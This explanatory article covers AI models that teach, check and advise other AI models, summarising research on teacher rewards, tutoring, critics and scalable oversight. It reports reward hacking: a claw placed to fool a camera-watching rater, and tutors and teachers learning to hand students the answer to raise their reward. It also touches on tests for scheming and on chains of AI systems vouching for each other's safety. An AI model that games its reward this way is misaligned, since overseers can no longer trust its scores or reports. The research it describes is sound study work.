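# AI agents that supervise and teach other AI agents, and who oversees them

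## What does it mean for one AI to supervise another, and why is it done?

Some AI systems now oversee other AI systems. They write lessons for a model still in training, look for mistakes in another model's work, suggest what it should try next, or split a large job among several models and combine the results. A system that does any of these things is a supervisor, and the system it oversees is a worker if that system's job is to carry out a task. Both usually run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text and computer code.

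In a hypothetical example, a company sells software by subscription, and a bug charges some customers twice at the end of the month. The company gives the bug report to a coding agent, which finds and edits the billing routine, runs the tests and submits a patch (a proposed change to the program). A second model, the critic, reads the patch and reports that it works for monthly plans but that customers on annual plans are still charged twice. A third model, the teacher, prepares practice problems and worked explanations for the model that will replace the coding agent. Because the critic can also be wrong, a fourth model, the meta-verifier, checks whether the annual-plan fault is real.

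AI critics, at least, are already an ordinary product. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a service in which a team of agents reviews every pull request (a developer's request to merge a change into shared code). Anthropic uses it on nearly all of its own pull requests.

The coding agent counts as an agent because it works in a loop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of such a system: it receives a broad goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, acts through software tools or other agents, and uses the results to revise its plan until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The definition also requires that people check on the system far less often than it acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists delegating tasks to other agents among the things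 an agent may do, so an agent with its own subordinates is not unusual.

### How training works

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One way to adjust them is distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a student model learning to imitate the outputs of a more powerful teacher.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from scores on its attempts at a task. Suppose the coding agent attempts the billing bug sixteen times. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and does the same with thousands of other bugs. If the score depends only on whether the final patch works, it is an outcome reward. The score can also come from another model that reads and grades the patch, in which case the agent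 learns to produce whatever that model grades highly.

Engineers often train one model of a pair while freezing the other, which means keeping its parameters fixed. If the company trains the critic and freezes the coding agent, any improvement in the agent's second drafts has to come from better comments.

To find out whether the critic works well, the company also needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer, established independently of the models under test. Engineers can create some by planting bugs in working code and recording where they put them. For a lot of real work, ground truth is unavailable or not yet available.

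### Four roles

Supervisors differ in what they hand over and in what would count as doing the job well.

| Role | What the supervisor produces | What counts as success | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Lessons, practice problems, demonstrations | What the student can do afterwards, without the teacher | The successor fixes bugs it could not fix before |
| Checking | A verdict, a score or a list of faults | Agreement with ground truth | The critic flags the annual-plan fault and lets sound patches through |
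| Advising | Feedback or a suggested next step | A better result from the worker on this task | The agent's second patch works for both kinds of plan |
| Managing | Assignments, instructions and a combined result | The team finishes the job at an acceptable cost | A manager gives the billing code to one agent and the tests to another |

A supervisor that gives a verdict or score on finished work is a verifier, and one that gives written feedback or advice is a critic. The same model can do both but be much better at one. If a verifier correctly rejects the billing patch without giving a reason, the coding agent learns little about how to fix it. A critic may point to a real weakness without being able to tell whether the finished patch is correct. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) hypothesises that a weaker model can usefully criticise work on a task that it could neither solve nor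 judge as a whole.

Teaching and advising can look identical at the time, since in both cases one model explains something to another. The difference shows later, when the successor has to work without the teacher. If it fixes bugs only while the teacher is there to prompt it, the teacher gave good advice but didn't teach it to fix bugs itself.

Adding a manager introduces failures that a single agent does not have. Syed and colleagues call the manager an orchestrator, which assigns tasks to sub-agents and collects their results. They list cascading failures and confusion over authority among the problems of such hierarchies. One bad assignment from the orchestrator can spoil the work of sub-agents that followed their instructions exactly.

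### Why not leave it to people?

People can do all four jobs. The most immediate reason for giving them to machines is volume. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, cite a GitHub figure of more than 17 million pull requests a month from coding agents in June 2026. They also examined 50 documents in which companies, project maintainers and individual developers discussed the strain. The complaint that reviewers could not keep up appeared in 35. Vendors, who have review tools to sell, wrote 22 of the 50 documents, but this was the only complaint found in every category of source, including maintainers.

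The best close-up comes from a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Automated review filled the gap:

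| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that undid an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. This measure would not reveal defects that nobody has noticed yet, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The data also come from a single company that pushed unusually hard for AI and did not cap spending on the tools.

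Something similar happens in popular open-source repositories, where *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of agent-written pull requests. Of the 12,975 that did get a review, agents alone reviewed 7,625. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that no person looked at may be lower than these figures suggest.

Training requires even more judgements than deployment. Tallinn and Ngo point out in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that a training run can involve billions of steps, far more than people could rate one by one. Developers therefore train a reward model to imitate human ratings and use it for most of the scoring.

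Human experts are also slow and scarce, as *Can we safely automate alignment research?* puts it, and AI-written work does not seem to take them less effort to review than work by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-authored changes there took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

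More money for reviewers would ease both of those problems, but it would help less with work that people cannot easily judge. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a model to determine which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records. To grade the answer properly, a lawyer would have to go through the records too, and training requires many grades. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising models accurately as their tasks outgrow what people can efficiently verify.

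A judge that takes a shortcut can end up rewarding the wrong behavior. Tallinn and Ngo recount an experiment in which a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the person rewarded that. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. A wider camera view would have shown that the claw wasn't holding the ball. It is much less obvious what the equivalent check would be for the legal records, or for a chess move that experts cannot tell from a blunder.

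### Is checking easier than doing?

Using an AI supervisor makes most sense when judging an answer is easier than producing one. Otherwise, a model could check the coding agent only if it were good enough to replace it. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, Wei gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) adds more practical examples. A programmer can run code to see if it works, a proof assistant such as Lean can check a formal proof, and anyone can click a link to see whether the page exists.

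Mathematical proofs show why checking an answer can be so much easier than finding one. Bonato (2018) describes the excitement when someone posted a supposed solution to P versus NP, a famous open problem that asks whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. Readers soon found a gap. They could do this without solving the problem because a proof fails if any necessary step fails, and whoever finds the bad step can point to it for others to confirm. Certifying a correct proof takes more work because every step must hold, but the reader still has a definite list of steps to check.

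Verification is not always easier than generation, however. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample from computer science. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. The post concludes only that verification is easier than generation among problems that are easy to verify.

The premise may fail in practice for long research projects. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), considers what happens when AI agents research whether a new AI system is safe. It separates crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about what a good answer is. The trouble comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

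In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, a research agent builds a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden objective, and names the file "scheming_test.py", which may reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer looking for human mistakes may not think to check. Other flaws are visible only when results are considered together. Suppose twenty experiments all suggest that a new system is safe, but all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Someone who checks them one at a time could find each properly done and still come away far too confident, because together they are much weaker evidence than twenty independent results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such errors could slip through, but have not measured how often they do. In many sciences, later work exposes the mistake, but after a flawed safety assessment the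 developer may deploy a dangerous system before that happens.

The billing patch falls between the proof and the research project. Tests can check much of it, but only in the situations somebody thought to test, and nobody thought to test annual plans.

### The recursive problem

A supervisor's mistakes affect the work it checks and the systems it trains. If the critic tends to overlook faults in annual plans, patches with those faults go into the product. If the company also uses the critic's scores as a reward, the coding agent learns that such patches score well and produces more of them. The teacher also passes its errors on to the successor, and may pass on any aims it has picked up that its developers never intended. So the company can trust the worker only as far as it can trust the supervisor. When the supervisor is an AI, somebody has to ask how far it can be trusted, and then ask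 the same about whatever checks it. Tallinn and Ngo use the term "recursive supervision" for an arrangement in which one AI supervises another, which might then supervise another, and so on.

Scoring errors can pass from one model to the next, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows with a harmless example. The company had trained its models with a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, but the reward also favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, yet the habit spread to answers without it. Some of the outputs that mentioned these creatures then ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5, a later model that never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned them even more. Finding the cause took months, even though any user could see the error.

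The evidence that aims or traits pass from one model to another is stranger and less settled. In work on subliminal learning, experimenters instruct a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then have it produce sequences of numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes how a student trained on those numbers often becomes more likely to show the trait, even though the data never mentions it and a person reading the numbers would find nothing to object to. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning a model with less compute. That study used models whose parameters are public, but earlier experiments also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning method, so it is unclear whether the explanation covers those results.

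The stakes are highest when each generation of AI helps approve the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which Agent 0 supplies the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people do less of the work at each step. They argue that this plan could go wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss. If one of those errors produces a false assurance about Agent 1, that agent then helps assess Agent 2.

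## How is an AI trained to teach another AI?

The model that fixes bugs best can be a poor teacher for the new coding agent in the billing example. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained two teachers from the same 7-billion-parameter model. One learned to solve problems by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the other learned to explain solutions it had been given. Each teacher then wrote worked examples for a fresh copy of the original model, which was afterwards trained by reinforcement learning. On three hard tests of maths and science, the solver's student averaged 38.6%, slightly worse than the 40.8% of a copy that had no teacher, while the explainer's student averaged 50.5%. The explainer had also practised on worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so the different training objective may not explain the whole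 gap.

Larger models have trouble with teaching too. *SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which none of 16 leading models scored above 56% on tutoring criteria written by experts. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) traces the weakness to how language models learn. Much of the text they learn from puts an answer straight after a question, and later training favours replies that help immediately, whereas a good tutor's question may only help several turns later.

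Researchers were training AI teachers before language models could hold a conversation. In reinforcement learning work from that time, agents learned when to advise one another on what to do next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also describes teachers that chose a student's next task based on how much progress the student was making. With language models, the lesson can be text, and researchers need a way to score it.

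### Explaining a known answer

A model that learns by solving problems gets no useful signal from a problem it never solves. Cetin and colleagues avoid this by giving the teacher the answer, much as a schoolteacher works from a book of solutions. Training goes as follows:

1. The teacher receives a problem together with its full solution.
2. It writes 64 different explanations, each leading step by step from the problem to the solution.
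3. A program places each explanation between the problem and the solution, in the format the student uses for its own reasoning.
4. A frozen student model reads the result, and the program records how probable the student considered each token (a word or piece of a word).
5. Those probabilities determine the explanation's reward.

The reward combines two quantities:

reward = solution score − 3 × mismatch penalty

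The solution score is high when the student, after reading the explanation, assigns high probability to the solution's tokens. It is the average log-probability of those tokens plus 0.01 times the lowest one. A log-probability is zero for a token given a probability of 1, and more negative for less likely tokens. Including the lowest value keeps the average from hiding a single step that the student rated very unlikely.

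The mismatch penalty applies to the teacher's explanation. At each token, the program compares the teacher's forecast of what comes next, made with access to the solution, with the student's forecast, made from only the problem and the explanation so far. It measures the difference between them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is the average divergence over the explanation, plus 0.01 times the largest. This discourages the teacher from making leaps that would look arbitrary to anyone without the solution.

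The student doesn't have to solve anything during this stage, so every explanation gets a graded score, even on problems far too hard for the student or the teacher to solve alone.

Afterwards, Cetin and colleagues trained students on the teacher's explanations, then tested the students without the teacher. For comparison, they used existing explanations that DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, had written and another model had tidied up. The table shows average accuracy on the three tests.

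| Student | Problems studied | Before | After DeepSeek-R1's explanations | After the 7-billion-parameter teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1,000 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32 billion parameters | 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The lead over DeepSeek-R1 is small with the full set of problems. On one of the three tests, a competition with only 30 questions, the lead is a single question for each size of student. But it is impressive that a teacher with about a hundredth of the parameters can match DeepSeek-R1, even with a student much larger than itself.

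Cetin and colleagues also found direct evidence that explanations with higher rewards produce better students. They generated 16 explanations for every problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. The students' results followed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.89.

How well a student can predict a teacher's wording also seems to affect how much it learns. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) had several candidate teachers rephrase the same maths problems and measured how well the student could predict each one's wording. Students learned most from the teachers whose wording they predicted best. Jin and colleagues suggest that a student can then focus on the solution rather than on unfamiliar phrasing.

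### Small teachers that write instructions

A teacher may not need the answer. In *WST* (weak-to-strong transfer), Ge, Li and Huang (2025) trained small models to write instructions for larger ones. The teacher reads a question and writes instructions, the student answers after reading them, and a program scores the answers. The teacher's reward is the average score minus the student's average over ten unaided attempts. If a student gets four of ten attempts right on its own and seven of ten with the instructions, the reward is 0.3. The reward is negative if the instructions make the student do worse.

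Training changes only the teacher's parameters, so the method works with a student that a developer can use but not retrain, as is usually the case with commercial models. It differs from training a strong model on a weak model's labels, where the strong model learns to reproduce the weak model's answers.

Ge and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to teach maths to a student model with 7 billion, and a teacher with only 0.5 billion to make a similar student more helpful and less harmful. They report relative improvements of 98% and 45% on two sets of maths problems and 134% on helpfulness and harmlessness. Relative improvements can look large when the starting score is low. The 134% is especially hard to interpret because it is the change in a reward model's score, which has no natural zero.

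Before training, the same small models gave no such benefit. Instructions from GPT-4o-mini, a much more capable model that had not been trained to teach, made students slightly worse on one of the maths sets and on helpfulness and harmlessness.

Under the definitions used earlier, this is closer to advising than to teaching, since the student needs new instructions for every question.

### Sherpa: tutoring students with different preferences

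Sherpa, a method from Xu and colleagues, trains a teacher with 8 billion parameters to hold a conversation with a frozen student with 1.7 billion. They work on competition-style maths problems that the teacher can handle but the student cannot reliably solve, with 759 for training and 528 for testing.

Each lesson begins with preparation, in which the teacher privately solves the problem and keeps its draft as notes. During tutoring, it exchanges up to ten messages with the student, reasoning privately before each one, and can stop early. For the test, the student attempts the original problem eight times with the conversation in view. It also makes eight attempts without the conversation, which gives the starting point:

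reward = success rate after tutoring − success rate before tutoring

Because the student is frozen, the teacher cannot change how well it does before the lesson. Maximising improvement is therefore the same as maximising success after the lesson.

Xu and colleagues gave students different hidden preferences, because a teacher has no reason to adapt if the same explanation works for every student. Six types of student each prefer a different kind of help: a diagnosis of the latest attempt, an explanation of why a step is valid, a split of the problem into subgoals, a demonstration of a single step, an independent check of a result, or a comparison of two approaches. A seventh type has no preference. The teacher has to infer the student's type from its replies.

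Simply prompting a model to have a preference did not work well. When a lesson didn't suit them, prompted students often complained and then carried on solving the problem anyway. Xu and colleagues instead placed two gates between the teacher and the student, each operated by a language model:

- The guidance gate blocks any message that contains the final answer.
- The adaptive gate blocks any message that does not fit the student's hidden preference.

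A blocked message never reaches the student. The teacher receives a scripted reply instead, such as "Tell me the step-by-step plan", and can try again.

This makes it harder to decide which messages should get credit for a successful lesson. Suppose the student's success rate rises from two in eight to six in eight, so that the lesson earns 0.5. Sherpa gives 0.5 to each message that got through and 0 to each blocked one, which the student never saw. It then subtracts the average credit at the same turn in the other lessons on that problem. If that average is 0.3, a message that got through ends up with +0.2 and a blocked one with −0.3, before some rescaling. The teacher learns to write more messages like the ones that got through. Withholding credit from blocked messages mostly saves computing. Partway through training, a version that didn't do this had reached nearly the same accuracy (58.6%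 against 59.5%) but had generated far more text.

The table shows how often students solved the test problems after a lesson. Three of the preferences never appeared in training.

| Teacher | All seven kinds of student | Student with no preference | Three kinds absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 36% | – | – |
| Untrained | 48.6% | 53.2% | 47.9% |
| Trained only on students with no preference | 52.0% | 63.1% | 48.3% |
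| Trained only on students that want subgoals | 68.2% | 78.7% | 59.9% |
| Trained on four kinds of student | 69.0% | 76.2% | 65.1% |

Some of the improvement comes from learning to get messages past the gates. The untrained teacher got 44.6% of its messages through, while the teacher trained on four kinds of student got 57.4% through. But the trained teacher also did much better with students that had no preference to satisfy, so getting past the gates cannot explain all of the improvement. Its messages were also more useful, with a single accepted message raising accuracy by 24.7 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points for the untrained teacher.

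The jump from 52.0% to 69.0% is weaker evidence for training on varied students than it appears. A teacher trained only on students who wanted subgoals reached 68.2%, and repeated runs of the main method differed by more than that 0.8-point gap. Xu and colleagues suspect that splitting a problem into subgoals is good for this student in general. Variety did help with unfamiliar preferences and on MathTutorBench, a separate test of tutoring. According to the benchmark's scoring model, the teacher trained on four kinds of student beat replies from human teachers 79.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the subgoals-only teacher.

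Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved more of the benchmark's maths problems than the Sherpa teacher (97.6% against 93.2%) and was far better at finding where a student had gone wrong (80.3% against 30.3%), but it scored lower on tutoring replies (72.4%). Sherpa's training improved its teacher's replies to students but lowered its score for finding their mistakes from 37.1% to 30.3%.

### Continuing from the student's own work

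Diagnosis matters a great deal in on-policy distillation, which trains a student on its own attempts and not on the teacher's. The student writes a solution and the teacher rates every token of it:

rating = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. The student gets detailed feedback on the situations its own reasoning leads to, including its mistakes.

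This assumes that the teacher can understand someone else's half-finished solution. Suppose the student drops a minus sign in the third line. A teacher that would easily have solved the problem from the beginning may accept the error and rate the wrong steps after it highly.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, trained a teacher for this situation. They collected solutions from the student, cut them off at various points, and had the teacher continue them. The teacher could not see the answer or change what the student had written, so it had to correct any error in its continuation. The reward was 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then froze the teacher and trained the student by distillation from it, both with and without "handoffs", in which the teacher briefly takes over when it would stop to reconsider and the student would not.

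The averages below cover eight sets of maths problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 22.5% before distillation and had no help on the final tests.

| Teacher | Solves problems alone | Finishes the student's partial solutions | Student after distillation | Student after distillation with handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Trained to solve whole problems | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 45.4% |
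| Trained on partial solutions | 60.2% | 56.7% | 41.3% | 47.7% |

Training the teacher to solve whole problems raised its own score by almost four points but left its student's score essentially unchanged. Training it on partial solutions raised the student's score by about two points, even though that teacher was slightly worse at solving problems alone. Handoffs helped more, adding five to six points whichever teacher was used. They account for most of the 8.3-point gain that Ma and colleagues achieved over standard on-policy distillation.

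The two-point gain appears to be real. It was present on average over three runs, and using the prepared teacher also improved two other distillation methods by about two points each. A student with 0.6 billion parameters also improved, although the teacher's training had not included that student's work.

### Teachers that give away the answer

If a teacher's reward depends on the student's score, the easiest way to increase the reward may be to tell the student the answer, which is a form of reward hacking. When Cetin and colleagues removed the mismatch penalty, their teacher stopped explaining and repeated the solution instead. Students trained on its output averaged 34.1%, down from 39.2% before any teaching.

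Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, directly penalized the tutor for giving away the answer. Their reward combined the student's success with the quality of the tutoring. But they tested the student on the problem it had just discussed, with the conversation still in view, so giving away the answer raised the first part of the reward while lowering the second. Whether the tutor learned to do so depended on how the two were weighted. In later tests by Macina and colleagues, that tutor gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, not much better than the 93% of the model it started from.

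Sherpa's guidance gate is stricter but narrower. It stops the teacher from giving the student the final answer but allows everything else, including a solution that lacks only its last line. Xu and colleagues chose this rule because broader judgements can also block legitimate help, such as a worked intermediate step. They found that penalising the teacher for blocked messages made matters worse. Under the heavier of two penalties, its score for tutoring replies fell from 79.2% to 66.0%. The students are tested on the same problem with the lesson in view, so some of their success may come from finishing work that the teacher had nearly completed.

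Macina and colleagues changed the test. Their tutor, Eduardo, discusses one problem with a frozen student, which then has to solve a variant with different numbers or a different story. Before the test, a program replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder, so the student has only its own side of the conversation to work from. A positive gain counts as a share of the possible improvement:

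gain = (success rate after − success rate before) ÷ (1 − success rate before)

A student that goes from 40% to 55% has made a quarter of the possible improvement, for a gain of 0.25. A language model also checks that everything the tutor told the student was correct and that the tutor did not give the student the solution. A tutor that fails either check receives a fixed penalty, however much the student improved.

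The new problem and the hidden words make telling useless, but they weren't enough to keep the tutor from doing it. When Macina and colleagues removed the checks, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% when the checks were in place. The student's gain was almost identical, at 0.23 and 0.25. Telling no longer helped the tutor, but it didn't hurt either, and they write that a behavior with no penalty is not unlearned. Testing on a new problem also mattered. Without it, a scoring model rated the tutor's replies above a human teacher's in 56% of cases, down from 78%. These comparisons come from one training run of each version with a small tutor.

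| Method | What the student faces after the lesson | What discourages telling | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | The same problem, with the conversation in view | A weighted penalty | Telling still raises the student's score |
| Cetin and colleagues | The known solution, whose probability it estimates | A penalty for steps the student would not expect | Every problem needs a written solution |
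| Xu and colleagues | The same problem, with accepted messages in view | A gate that blocks the final answer | An almost complete solution gets through |
| Macina and colleagues | A new variant, with the tutor's words hidden | Pass-or-fail checks | Trained tutors still tell in 9% to 32% of conversations |

Withholding the answer from the teacher helps, but the teacher can still give it away. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) reports an audit of several teacher models, in which no more than 5% of replies leaked information that made the problem trivial. Leaks were rarest when the teacher had no access to the answer. Eduardo never sees the reference solution, but it can work out the answer and reveal it. Ge and colleagues' reward contains no rule against revealing answers, but they have some protection because their teacher is worse at maths than its student, so its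 own answer will often be wrong.

Cetin and colleagues could see the damage from copied answers because they trained the student and then tested it alone. If the student's parameters stay fixed, a copied answer and a real explanation can produce the same score, so designers have to add a separate rule against giving the student the answer.

### How far the results reach

Most of this work uses mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Cetin and colleagues included some coding and science, and Ge and colleagues included helpfulness, but the conversational tutors taught only mathematics. Sherpa's guidance gate looks for a number equal to the correct answer. With a billing bug, which has no such number, it would be harder to tell when the teacher had given too much away. Many different patches could fix the bug, and a hint about the right function may be most of the solution.

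A teacher can also become too used to one student. Xu and colleagues trained a Sherpa teacher only on students without preferences, and it helped the model it had practised with. But when they gave it a student from another model family, Llama, that student scored 33.1%, compared with 37.5% under an untrained teacher. Training the teacher on four kinds of student avoided the problem and raised the Llama student's score to 53.5%.

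There is less evidence for human learners. Xu and colleagues had 96 high school teachers compare individual replies, and the teachers preferred the trained tutor's in 79.6% of comparisons, excluding ties. This comparison measured what teachers judged to be good teaching, but not whether pupils learned anything. Macina and colleagues point out that simulated students lack a human learner's working memory, emotions and typical misconceptions.

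Short lessons are also a drawback because a good teacher gradually withdraws help and sets independent work, and the benefits take more than one problem to appear. Eduardo's lessons cover a single problem, and by the end of training the tutor had stopped assigning independent work. But it asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, though the reward did not explicitly include this.

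The most basic limit is how much the student keeps after the lesson. Cetin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both changed their students' parameters through training, so the students could use what they had learned after the teacher was gone. In the other experiments, the students' parameters stayed fixed. Eduardo's student at least has to work without the tutor's words, but it still has its own notes from the conversation. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) instead keeps the teacher fixed and trains the student to make better use of feedback during a conversation. That skill can last, but what the student learns about a particular problem lasts only while the conversation is in its context. If someone deletes the conversation after a Sherpa lesson, the student goes back to solving 36% of the problems.

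## How is an AI trained to check and advise on another AI's work?

Suppose the critic in the billing example comments that customers on annual plans will still be charged twice. To train the critic, the company has to decide how much to reward that comment. It could ask an engineer to rate the comment, or plant the fault itself so that it knows in advance what a good comment should mention. It could also give the comment to the coding agent and test the next patch, or wait to see what developers do with the code.

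| Source of the reward | What a critic can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | Which comments reviewers find accurate and useful | Faults that reviewers overlook |
| Planted faults | How to find a fault that is certainly there | Kinds of fault that nobody thinks to plant |
| The worker's later success | Which comments lead to better work | Whether the comment was true, or just gave away the answer |
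| Events in real use | Which work people keep | Problems nobody notices, and most work, which never gets a label |

### Human ratings and planted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early critic for computer code, was trained on the first two sources together. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 model write several critiques of the same piece of ChatGPT's code. Paid contractors ranked the critiques, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The proof verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 also started from human scores.

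Ratings are only useful if the contractors giving them can tell whether a critique is right. A contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may miss the same bug the critic missed. Many answers also contain no serious fault, so ranking critiques of them teaches the critic little.

McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code ChatGPT had written. Each contractor described the bug they added as though they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention.

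Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse on both planted bugs and bugs ChatGPT had made by itself. GPT-4 replaced the human raters in this comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to, and that the reward model therefore learned from noisier rankings.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. It also found mistakes in ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a contractor reviewed the answer again with its critique, the contractor lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Without a critique,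 a second contractor did so only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from contractors deferring to the critique, but probably not all of it.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. This is difficult to fix through training, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. Planted bugs also differ from the mistakes models make naturally. They were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. They were also in short snippets of code, so the critic was not trained on faults spread over several files, as the billing bug might be.

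### Scoring a comment by the next draft

Training doesn't need people to do the scoring if a program can test the result. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic this way with a method called CTRL. The critic reads a programming problem and a draft solution, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A coding model, whose weights stay fixed, revises the draft using the critique. The critic earns 1 if the revised code passes every test and 0 otherwise.

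An untrained critic's comments rarely turn a failing program into a working one, so this reward gives it little to learn from at first. Xie and colleagues therefore first ran each draft, showed the critic the test results and error messages, and had it write a critique using them. They then trained it to write the same critiques without seeing the results or messages. After this preliminary stage, they used reinforcement learning, in which the critic wrote several critiques of each draft and learned from how their rewards compared.

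The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. The coding model and the critic both began as copies of the same 32-billion-parameter model. The last two columns are shares of all drafts.

| Critic | Solutions that pass after one revision | Wrong drafts put right | Right drafts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
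| After the preliminary stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The untrained critic spoiled nearly as many drafts as it fixed. After reinforcement learning, the critic fixed more drafts and spoiled far fewer. It did as well as an untrained critic that could see the test results. After five rounds of criticism and revision, 16.24% of solutions passed.

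The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger coding model that it had not trained with. GPT-4o's pass rate on the same problems rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one revision. But on LiveCodeBench, a different set of problems, GPT-4o scored higher with the untrained critic's comments (35.36%) than with the trained critic's (33.39%). So a critic trained to help one model may not be the best adviser for a stronger one.

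The critic learned different skills in CTRL's two training stages. The preliminary stage, which used actual test results, made its verdicts more accurate, raising its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, from 61.2% to 68.6%. Its comments did not raise the pass rate, however. Reinforcement learning then improved the results of its advice but left its F1 score almost unchanged, at 69.1%. Rewarding a critic for the results of its advice mainly makes it a better adviser, so a company that wants reliable verdicts has to train for those too.

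The worker's response to criticism matters as well. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, studied models that receive criticism, and found that the accuracy of Qwen3-max on biology questions fell from 51.2% to 48.8% after a round of it, because the model abandoned more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. A reward for the final answer alone cannot separate these cases. A model that corrects a mistake earns the same as one that was right from the start, and a model that gives up a right answer earns the same as one that never knew it. Their alternative reward depends on both answers:

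| First answer | Answer after criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

With this reward and some extra training in formatting answers, a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5%. Rewarding only the final answer produced little gain.

CTRL is less exposed to this problem because it compares critiques of the same draft. A critique that leads the worker to break a correct draft scores below the others. But no critic can fully protect a worker that accepts any criticism.

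### Caddie: advice during a task

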